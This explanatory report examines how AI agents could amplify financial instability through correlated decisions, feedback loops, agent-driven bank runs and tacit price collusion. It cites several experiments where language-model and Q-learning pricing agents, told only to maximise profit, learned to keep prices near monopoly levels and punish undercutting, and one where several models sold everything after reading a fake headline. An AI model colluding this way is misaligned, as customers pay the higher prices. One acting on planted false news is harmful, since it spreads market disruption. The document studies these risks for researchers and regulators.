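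The commentary was an extreme case because it was unanimous and constant and included instructions. The market was also much simpler than a real one, with only one stock. Each simulation used a single model family, so the experiment could not show how much a mixture of models would help. Ross and colleagues repeated each condition only three to five times. They varied the proportion of traders that were models but did not test the formula's prediction that the effect persists as the total number of traders grows.

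Even without bad information, a shared model can make a group's decisions worse. The theory goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would rank the candidates independently and might catch a mistake in the algorithm's ranking.

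A small calculation with one of the paper's ranking models shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time.

| Ranking used | Average value of one firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own evaluators | 1.241 |
| One firm uses the algorithm, its rival an evaluator | 1.277 for the firm with the algorithm |
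| Both firms use the algorithm | 1.236 |
| One firm uses an evaluator, its rival the algorithm | 1.229 for the firm with the evaluator |

A firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, both end up slightly worse off than if the algorithm had never existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions, without any unexpected shock. Each firm's choice is reasonable, as was each saver's choice of a good assistant.

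The loss in this calculation is under half a percent, and the theorem does not show that losses are usually large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms receive shared advice. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such a market, but leaves the question open for other models.

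A small average loss can include large losses for particular people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to screen real CVs and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, in which case the comparison exaggerates the effect of the models' similarity.

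### Less herding, but the same actions

Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, found a more reassuring result. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100, but replaced the professionals with four language models. Each trader could see the earlier trades and received a private signal about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time. In one version, the models followed their own signal in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a version with more uncertainty, the figures were 97% and 51%.

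The models also formed fewer *cascades*, in which traders take the same action regardless of their own signals. In their slides *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) report that cascades made up 9% of the models' decisions in the first version and none in the second, compared with 19% and 12% for the professionals. In the cascades they did form, the models traded against the crowd. The economists conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

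However, the models avoided herding because they largely ignored the earlier trades, not because they had good judgement. In the more uncertain version, this made them miss chances to profit by copying others in over a third of their decisions. In one case, after a series of purchases, a model valued the asset at 30 because of a bad signal, when it was worth 83 with the purchases taken into account. When Hansen and Lee told the models when it was profitable to follow the crowd, cascades rose to 59% of decisions. A company that tunes its trading agents for profit might teach them to do the same.

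These findings seem to conflict with those of Ross and colleagues because the two experiments gave the agents different kinds of information. In the herding experiment, traders had separate signals. Suppose a million agents each receive their own signal, which is right 70% of the time, and follow it. If the asset is valuable, about 700,000 agents buy and 300,000 sell. If they all share one signal instead, there is a 70% chance that all of them buy and a 30% chance that all of them sell. Each agent is as accurate as before, and none is copying another, but the effective number of decision-makers, given the asset's value, has fallen from a million to one.

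Following the signal consistently makes this worse. Three of the four models followed it every time in the more uncertain version, so copies with the same signal would have acted identically. The professionals followed theirs only about half the time and would probably have disagreed more. A shared quirk has the same effect as a shared signal. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad news, the models traded in the wrong direction in 25% of decisions.

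Different models can also react identically to the same news. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed a fake headline to models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and all three sold their entire holding. They did so again after reading the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. This is a bad sign for the savers with five providers. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue mathematically that a shared model exposes every agent to the same fault and that adding more agents does not reduce the risk, though their numbers are only illustrative.

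Which experiment is closer to real life depends on how much each assistant knows that the others don't. Liu, discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a conference, asked what would count as private information for an AI agent when almost everything available to it is public. An assistant knows some things about its user, such as when the rent is due or whether there is a second bank account. In the savings case, whether savers had a second account determined whether they left, but the 300,000 who had one still acted alike.

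Nobody seems to have measured how much such details make real assistants behave differently. The nearest evidence comes from Begin and colleagues, who gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation between the copies fell from 0.60 to 0.44, making the ten of them equivalent to 2 independent forecasters instead of 1.6.

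## Feedback: when each sale or withdrawal prompts the next

Correlation was enough to drain the invented bank, because 300,000 accounts reacted to the same rumour. Feedback can do similar damage when only a few accounts act at first. Their sales or withdrawals lower a price or lengthen a queue, and other assistants respond to that change by selling or withdrawing too. These assistants may run on different models and may never have seen the original rumour.

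### How a small fall becomes a large one

Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 2%. Some investors have a standing instruction to sell when prices fall, and their sales lower prices by another 1%. The same instruction then applies to that 1% fall and leads to sales that lower prices by a further 0.5%, and so on. The *loop gain*, *k*, is the further price move that automated reactions add per unit of an initial price move. In this case it is 0.5, and the total fall is

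2% × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 2% × 1/(1 − 0.5) = 4%.

When the loop gain, *k*, is below 1, automated reactions multiply an initial move by 1/(1 − *k*). A loop gain of 0.5 doubles a fall, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.95 multiplies it by 20. If *k* is 1 or more, each round of selling lowers the price at least as much as the one before, and the fall continues until the sellers run out of shares, new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading.

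The best-known rule of this kind is *portfolio insurance*, which pension funds and other large American investors used in the 1980s to limit their losses. In a simple version, a client with $100 wants to keep at least $80. The formula puts three times the $20 cushion, or $60, into shares and keeps the other $40 in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $54 and the client has $94. The cushion is now $14, so the formula allows $42 in shares and the client has to sell $12 worth. For every 1% that prices fall, the client sells about 2% of the shares.

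The strength of this feedback depends on how many other people use the formula. Saurabh Kohli, who made the previous section's estimate of two effective investors, also derives an expression for this strength, called the loop gain. In simplified form, it is the product of three quantities: the share of the market held by the formula's users, the percentage of their shares they sell for each 1% fall in prices, and the percentage by which prices fall when someone sells 1% of the market.

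Suppose the users hold 10% of the market, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 2%. Then *k* = 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, and a fall becomes about 1.7 times as large. If the users hold 20% of the market, *k* is 0.8 and a fall becomes five times as large. At 25%, *k* reaches 1. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a client cannot judge the danger from the formula alone, because the formula is the same in all three cases.

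By October 1987, formulas like this one governed between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. On 19 October the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell by 22.6%, and a handful of institutions accounted for a large share of the selling. The formulas covered only a few percent of the market, so their sales alone probably don't explain the whole crash. The economists Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland argued in 1990 that other investors made it worse because they could not tell sales by formula from sales by people acting on bad news. Leland was not a neutral observer, since he had helped to invent portfolio insurance.

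### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a loop of this kind began and ended within minutes. Share prices had been falling for most of the day because of worries about Greek government debt. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The investor, which the press identified as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect its shares against a further fall.

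The investor instructed an algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long it took.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts to sell. Many of the buyers are high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very fast and rarely hold a contract for long. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The high-frequency traders sell the contracts they have just bought, while the algorithm keeps selling. The E-mini falls by about 3% in four minutes. Other traders buy the cheap E-minis and sell the matching shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market. |
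| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The high-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth. They trade more than 27,000 in 14 seconds but end up with only about 200 more than before. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The E-mini steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| 2:47 | The Dow Jones index is down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. |
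| 3:00 | Most shares are back at prices that reflect what investors think they are worth. |

This loop involved trading volume as well as price. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so selling in proportion to volume is a reasonable way to avoid flooding the market. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders selling the same contracts to one another. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, which gave those traders even more contracts to sell. It finished the program in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier program of the same size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

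The fall also drove buyers away. Many trading firms' computers paused when prices moved too fast, and some firms left the market. A few well-known shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had intended to be filled. When buyers leave, each sale moves the price further and the loop gain rises, even if the sellers' rules stay the same. In the portfolio insurance example, if selling 1% of the market lowered prices by 4% instead of 2%, *k* would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

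The algorithm followed its instruction throughout, though nobody had authorized a 9% fall in the Dow. The investor presumably had a minimum acceptable price in mind but had not given it to the algorithm.

People still disagree about how much each party contributed. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, found no evidence that high-frequency trading in E-minis had contributed to the crash, and concluded that automated trading had helped to stabilize the market. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who used records of individual trades, concluded in 2014 that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by getting their trades in ahead of others. In the 2017 version of their study, they reported that the most active of these traders had followed the same trading pattern as on the three days before. If so, their programs did not malfunction, but their usual trading had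 a different effect in that day's market.

Another explanation involves *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with 22 criminal counts. Shortly before the crash, he had placed orders worth about $200 million betting that the market would fall, and he replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC concluded that he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

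With a loop gain of 0.8, four-fifths of a fall comes from the reactions and only one-fifth from whatever started it. Sarao could therefore have helped to start the crash and still account for a small part of its size, and the same is true of the large seller. Some commentators found it implausible that one man with adapted commercial software could have caused a trillion-dollar crash, and one compared blaming him to blaming lightning for a fire.

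### A simulated market of AI-advised clients

The 2010 crash mostly involved professional firms. To estimate what might happen if AI assistants managed a noticeable part of the stock market for ordinary clients, Kohli built a simulation in which each client's agent works through four steps:

1. The agent forms a view of how each of 20 shares will perform, which it partly shares with other clients' agents.
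2. The agent turns the view into an allocation, which is a target amount for each share. It only updates this when the client talks to it. On a quiet day the chance of that is about 10%, but after a market move of twice the typical size it is about 40%.
3. A risk check runs every day. Half of the agents cut their shares when prices swing by more than a set amount, and 30% of agents halve them once the client has lost more than 15% from the peak.
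4. The agent executes the resulting trades on the same day.

The simulation builds prices from the real returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks, and the agents' trades then push those prices up or down. The main result is the *tail loss*, the five-day fall due to the agents alone that is exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 62 basis points (0.62%) when agents managed 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. The exact levels are uncertain, since another set of runs with the standard settings gave 195.

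The tail loss therefore grows with adoption, but more slowly than adoption does, and the market does not suddenly become explosive at any level of adoption between 1% and 15%. This is because the simulation assumes that selling four times as much moves the price only about twice as far, an assumption with some support in trading data. Later rounds of selling then have less effect, and the feedback dies out.

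Kohli also tried a harsher version in which price falls were proportional to sales and every agent had an automatic risk rule. The tail loss rose from 308 basis points at a 5% share to 1,052 at 20%, but the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, which multiplies a fall by 1.06. This suggests that most of the simulated damage comes from agents selling at the same time because they see the same price swings, and only a little from agents reacting to one another's sales. But the simulation moves in one-day steps and the estimate measures how agents respond to the previous day's price change, so it would miss a loop that runs for a quarter of an hour, like the one in 2010.

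To isolate the effect of speed, Kohli compared the AI agents with a traditional robo-adviser, an automated investment service that follows fixed rules. It acted on the same views as the agents but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, with the reviews spread over the month. The agents' tail loss was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the robo-adviser's, depending on adoption. Each figure averages only three runs, and at 5% adoption the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79. The simulation is therefore better evidence that fast agents make falls worse than it is of the size of the effect.

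In the standard runs, one provider serves about 80% of clients. Surprisingly, spreading the clients evenly over ten providers changed the tail loss by only 0.2%, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Agents that share a view mostly move money from some shares to others, so the whole market falls only if many agents move from shares into cash at once. In the simulation, they do so because of the automatic risk rules and the burst of activity after large price moves.

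Concentration did matter when one provider's model went wrong. Kohli gave the clients of a single provider falsely pessimistic views for five days. At worst, the market fell by an extra 105 basis points when that provider served about 80% of clients, compared with 19 when it served 10%.

The finding about providers depends heavily on how the simulation separates views from risk rules. The risk rules are the same for every provider, so adding providers cannot make them more varied. A real assistant may have no separate risk rule. In the savings case, the instruction was to keep the money safe, and the shared model determined how. If different models would interpret such an instruction differently, adding providers could help after all.

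Kohli then replayed real market falls with and without the agents. The table gives results for a 10% share of the market, with margins of error.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change with agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 deeper (± 0.6) |
| 2008, global financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 shallower (± 0.3) |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 deeper (± 0.4) |
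| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.9 deeper (± 1.5) |
| 2020, COVID-19 | 39.7% | 8.6 deeper (± 1.1) |

The agents would have deepened the 2020 fall by about 858 basis points, from a loss of about 40% to one of about 48%. They also caused large falls during the long decline of 2008, but they sold early and had begun to buy again before the market reached its lowest point. Kohli concludes that the danger lies in fast falls and names 1987, 2018 and 2020 as examples. The replay supports this only for 2020, because the 2018 result is indistinguishable from zero and the data do not go back to 1987.

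All of this comes from one independent researcher's model, and no data exist on real AI-advised trading at the scale it assumes. Its agents follow programmed rules and are not language models. The model omits investors who deliberately buy bargains, although buyers like that ended the 2010 crash within minutes. It also omits investors who anticipate the agents' sales and sell first, which could make a fall worse.

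### Why it is prudent to leave a sound bank

Bank withdrawals can also prompt more withdrawals. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig gave the now-standard explanation in 1983. A bank that has to sell its loans in a hurry gets less than they are worth, and the loss falls on the savers who haven't withdrawn their money.

Suppose the rumour is false, and the invented bank has lent out the $8 billion it does not hold in cash as sound loans. The loans will bring in $8.3 billion by the end of the year, and savers who stay until then will get a $300 bonus. But if the bank has to sell loans immediately, buyers will pay only 70% of what it lent.

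| Savers who leave | Each saver who leaves gets | Each saver who stays gets |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $10,300 |
| 300,000 | $10,000 | about $9,740 |
| 500,000 | $10,000 | about $7,710 |
| Nearly all | $10,000 with a 76% chance, otherwise nothing | Nothing |

In the row with 300,000 departures, the bank pays the first $2 billion from cash. To raise another $1 billion, it has to sell loans worth $1.43 billion, which leaves $6.57 billion in loans. These grow to $6.82 billion by the end of the year, or about $9,740 for each of the 700,000 savers who stayed.

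A saver does better by staying if fewer than about 262,000 savers leave, and by leaving if more do. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If savers expect calm, they stay and the bank pays everyone in full. If they expect a run, each is right to leave, and together they cause the losses they feared. A saver who knows the rumour is false might still have to leave, because other savers might believe it.

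The arithmetic of loop gain also applies to withdrawals. Suppose the rumour itself leads 60,000 savers to leave, and every 100 withdrawals prompt another 50. In total, 120,000 savers leave, and the bank can pay them all in cash. If every 100 withdrawals prompt another 80 instead, 300,000 leave. This is as many as in the original savings case, but now four-fifths of them are responding to other savers.

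Assistants could raise or lower this number. An assistant that checks on the bank every few minutes will notice a queue that its user would have missed, and it shortens the time between one round of withdrawals and the next. A better-informed assistant might work out that the bank's loans are sound, but during a run that would not be reason enough to leave money in the bank. Deposit insurance is a better reason, and Diamond and Dybvig recommended it because an insured saver gets the money back whatever the others do.

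Their model explains why a run is possible but does little to explain when one starts or how quickly it spreads. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) studies these questions with a simulation in which a language model decides whether each depositor withdraws or stays. The depositors differ in how much weight they give to the bank's finances and to what others say. They communicate over a network based on Twitter activity in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

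Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers then withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it first. Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking's Trust Infrastructure* uses the $42 billion figure to illustrate how social media and instant payments have sped up bank runs.

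This happened without AI agents. Most of the money was above the insurance limit of $250,000 per customer, so customers had good reason to hurry. Many were start-ups that relied on the same few venture capital firms, some of which told them to move their money. Those firms had an effect rather like a shared assistant's, except that people still had to read the advice and make the transfers. In the savings case, 30% of the deposits leave in an hour.

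### What regulators fear and bankers doubt

In a speech on 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed how AI agents could drive bank runs (Barr 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles 2026) quotes his argument that customers once had to make transfers themselves, but an agent could detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. Runs could then "unfold in minutes", before banks could find enough cash or regulators could step in.

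Barr added that major banks had found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts and could not verify that the customers had consented. The headline of Charles's article describes this as access without permission, but an agent may have its user's permission and be unable to prove it to the bank. In a run, a bank could therefore be unable to tell 300,000 worried savers from a large fraud.

According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr was also concerned that traders in financial markets who use a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then cause wider disruption. But he said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously.

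Other authorities had already issued similar warnings. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, listed correlated trading and dependence on a few technology suppliers among the risks of AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that firms using AI to trade might, without intending to, act together in ways that make markets less stable.

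The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) describes tools that could instantly spread a customer's deposits across banks according to the customer's own criteria, such as interest and perceived safety. Identity checks might not slow these tools much, because a customer could upload the documents once and let the tool open accounts. In the savings case, 700,000 savers stayed only because they had no second account ready. A tool that could open one for them would remove the main obstacle that slowed the run. The IMF paper presents much more frequent runs as conceivable but does not forecast them.

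In the autumn of 2026, American bankers were discussing a slower kind of outflow. *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a note from the investment firm Apollo, suggested that assistants such as Meta's Muse could soon move household cash automatically from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5.0%. On $10,000, a household would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026), customers of just three US banks (JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo) keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing.

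Despite the name, this would differ from the kind of run that Diamond and Dybvig described, because a saver who wants a better rate gains from moving whether or not anyone else does, and has no need to move first. It could still lead to a run, because a bank that steadily loses deposits may have to sell assets at a loss to replace them. Silicon Valley Bank had been losing deposits for months before it sold its bonds. Banks can also use the technology to keep customers. PYMNTS notes that JPMorgan Chase's Smart Cash tool is meant to move clients' money automatically into better-paying products at the bank's own brokerage.

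As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of consumers' AI assistants causing a bank run or market crash. Experts quoted in the banking press think an agent-driven run is unlikely for now. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, attributes this to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, is less reassured and thinks Apollo's chief economist may be premature, but not by much.

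Inertia is a good reason to expect that few people will soon hand their savings to an agent. Once they have, it offers less protection against a bank run, because the agent will act even if its user does nothing. Deposit insurance may be a stronger reason to doubt that households' agents would cause a run, at least in the United States, where most households have far less than the insured limit of $250,000 in any one bank. An agent that takes the insurance into account has little reason to join a run. Company accounts often exceed the limit, so a run led by companies' agents is easier to imagine.

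The technical hurdles are partly the banks' own choice. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes how hard it is for banks to decide whether to trust a login that may come from the customer's own agent. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that US banks are limiting what agents can do. Such limits would slow an agent-driven run, but customers could still move the money themselves, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. Banks are competing with crypto firms for deposits, so a bank that keeps agents out may lose customers who want to use them.

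## Coordination without agreement: pricing agents that keep prices high

In a bank run, most of the people whose assistants take part end up worse off. Pricing agents, by contrast, can produce an outcome that nobody approved but that benefits their owners, because customers pay the higher prices. In the earlier example, a heatwave raised the price of fans from $40 to $50. Suppose instead that the weather is mild, only two shops sell fans, and each lets an AI agent set its price.

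### Two shops and two prices

Each shop pays $20 per fan. The two shops' fans are similar but not identical, so a shop that charges more than the other loses only some of its customers. A shop's daily sales are 80, minus twice its own price, plus the other shop's price. If both charge $40, each sells 40 fans a day and makes a profit of 40 × ($40 − $20) = $800. The table shows one shop's daily profit for each combination of prices.

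| | The other shop charges $40 | The other shop charges $50 |
|---|---|---|
| This shop charges $40 | $800 | $1,000 |
| This shop charges $50 | $600 | $900 |

The *competitive price*, $40 in this market, is the one at which neither shop can earn more by changing only its own price. The *monopoly price*, $50, is what a single owner of both shops would charge to earn as much as possible. The shops are engaging in tacit collusion if they hold the price above $40 without having agreed to.

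At $50, the shops together sell 60 fans a day instead of 80. The 60 remaining buyers pay $600 more in total, and another 20 people go without a fan they would have bought at $40. Counting both groups, customers lose about $700 a day, while the shops gain only $200.

If the shops traded for only one day, each would earn more by charging $40, whatever the other charged. The high price can last only if the shops compete repeatedly.

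### How a threat holds up a price

Suppose each shop follows a simple rule: charge $50 as long as the other shop does, but if it ever charges less, charge $40 from then on. A shop that cuts its price earns $1,000 instead of $900 on the first day and $800 instead of $900 on every later day. Whether the cut pays depends on how much the shop cares about later days. Let δ be the weight it gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Keeping the price at $50 is at least as good as cutting it if

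900/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000 + 800δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A shop that gives tomorrow at least half the weight of today has no reason to cut.

The threat also depends on the other shop noticing a price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to a seller that detects cuts only some of the time. In the fan market, if the other shop notices a cut only a quarter of the time, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes lowers the required weight, because a shop that cuts its price gains only a few minutes of extra sales before the other responds.

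Customers could also end up paying $50 without any threat. Both shops might use the same pricing tool, and the tool might overestimate what people will pay for a fan. This would be correlation, as in the savings case. Or each agent might have settled on $50 early and never tried $40 often enough to learn that it earns more. One way to tell these cases apart is to lower one shop's price and watch the other. If a threat is keeping prices high, the other agent cuts its price too, and the first shop loses money by cutting. If the agents have merely failed to learn, the first shop can stay at the lower price and continue to earn more.

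Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, show that a failure to learn can leave prices near the monopoly level. Their simulated sellers estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, ignore competitors' prices, and add small random changes to their prices to learn more. In three runs with identical settings, one pair of sellers ended up near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price and one in between. But if the sellers keep experimenting enough, prices always reach the competitive level. A seller that takes competitors' prices into account also earns more than one that ignores them, so Wu and Zeevi doubt that ignoring competitors reliably leads to high prices.

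### Programs that learn to punish

Most later experiments build on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Their sellers were programs that learned by trial and error, using a method called *Q-learning*. Each program kept a table of estimates of how much every possible price would earn in the long run, given the prices both sellers had just charged. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried a random one, and updated the table after each round. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices.

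In this market, a product costs 1 to make, the competitive price for two sellers is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.93. The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. This is the pattern one would expect from a threat to punish price cuts, and the programs learned it by themselves.

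Earlier pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, which makes it doubtful that shops would ever see this happen. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) shows that a more modern learning method can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, which is still almost six years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. Other researchers have argued that some of the high prices in such experiments arise because the programs experiment too little, so a high price alone is weak evidence that the threat of punishment is keeping prices up.

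### Language models told only to make money

Language models do not need this long training in the market, because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It was told to maximize its firm's long-run profit, and was told nothing about who or what set the other firm's price.

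The experiment compared two versions of the instruction, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first also told it not to take any action that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to consider risky or aggressive options and reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions, but much higher with the first. Total profits under that version came close to those of a monopoly, and some agents charged more than a monopolist would.

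When asked, agents with the first version also said that a lower price usually brings more sales, so the second version did not simply give its agents a fact that the others lacked. The difference seems to come from what the wording led the agents to concentrate on. Agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the rounds. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, much as the Q-learning programs did.

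A newer model, GPT-5.2, also produced high prices, but the size of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first version of the instruction, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second version, the average price was below the competitive level. Whether customers of these agents overpaid therefore depended on wording that a shop owner might choose without much thought.

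### Do different agents compete harder?

In all of these experiments, the sellers used the same kind of agent. Real competitors may buy different tools, which might bring prices down. Keppo and colleagues tested several differences with agents based on a DeepSeek model. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how much weight to give future profit.

| Sellers | Average price | Compared with 1.47 |
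|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | +22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | +10% |
| One sees the other's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | +7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | +21% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | +11% |

The first two differences fit the theory, because a short-sighted seller gives little weight to future punishment, and a seller that cannot see a price cut cannot punish it. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also kept prices within 8% of the competitive level. A difference in model size had little effect. The larger model set a high price early on, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow.

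The table understates how far four agents raised prices, because it measures every price against the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers compete harder, and with four of them the competitive price in this market is only about 1.33. The four agents' prices were about 23% above that. They still colluded less successfully than two agents, covering about 40% of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price, compared with about 70% for two.

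Keppo and colleagues got less encouraging results in a smaller check with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average. The price fell to 2.00 when one of them was short-sighted and to 2.09 when one could not see the other's past prices. All three prices are higher than a monopolist would charge, so making the agents different helped customers little. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion did lower prices.

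Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gave every seller the same instruction and information but varied which company's model the sellers used. Four sellers used the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek in 11 combinations, with 20 runs each. The table shows eight of these combinations. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Share of a monopoly's extra profit | Average price |
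|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying. The customers who stayed paid those high prices. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Gemini always opened at 3.00, so a market with two Gemini sellers tended to end up with high prices. When the other two sellers used Claude, the average price was close to the monopoly level. This price was lower than with four Gemini sellers, who sometimes got stuck at 3.00, but the sellers earned more. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly less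 collusive than the average single-model market, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price.

Lee calls these outcomes collusion, but the threat of retaliation behind them looks weak. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18% of the time. If three sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises by about 70%, and a seller that tried this might well have kept the gain. Some of the undercuts were as small as a cent, so a large one might have drawn a stronger response. Still, prices probably stayed high in good part because the agents stopped experimenting too early.

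A third study, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the choice of model may matter less than how a seller uses it. It covers markets where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, which normally pushes prices down almost to cost. Agents that set one price per round after reading the full price history, including the competitor's prices, could still keep prices high. Agents that read a summary of their own profits, and only occasionally updated a list from which prices were drawn at random, moved towards the competitive price. When different types of agent competed, one sometimes set a high price and the other stayed just below it, which kept both prices above cost.

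These studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion weakens when one seller has less reason or less ability to punish rivals. Lee gave all sellers the same goal and information, and found that using different models was not enough on its own to weaken collusion. In both studies, one model led and another followed. For a regulator, this means that having several AI providers is poor protection against high prices. Two shops with tools from different companies could even charge more than two shops with the same tool.

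### Traders that hold back

Professional traders can also gain by competing less. If several of them learn that a share is worth more than its price and all buy as much as they can, the price rises quickly and each earns little. They make a larger profit if they all buy cautiously, because the price then rises less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used Q-learning programs as the informed traders in a simulated market. The programs earned more than they would have in competition, without any agreement or communication.

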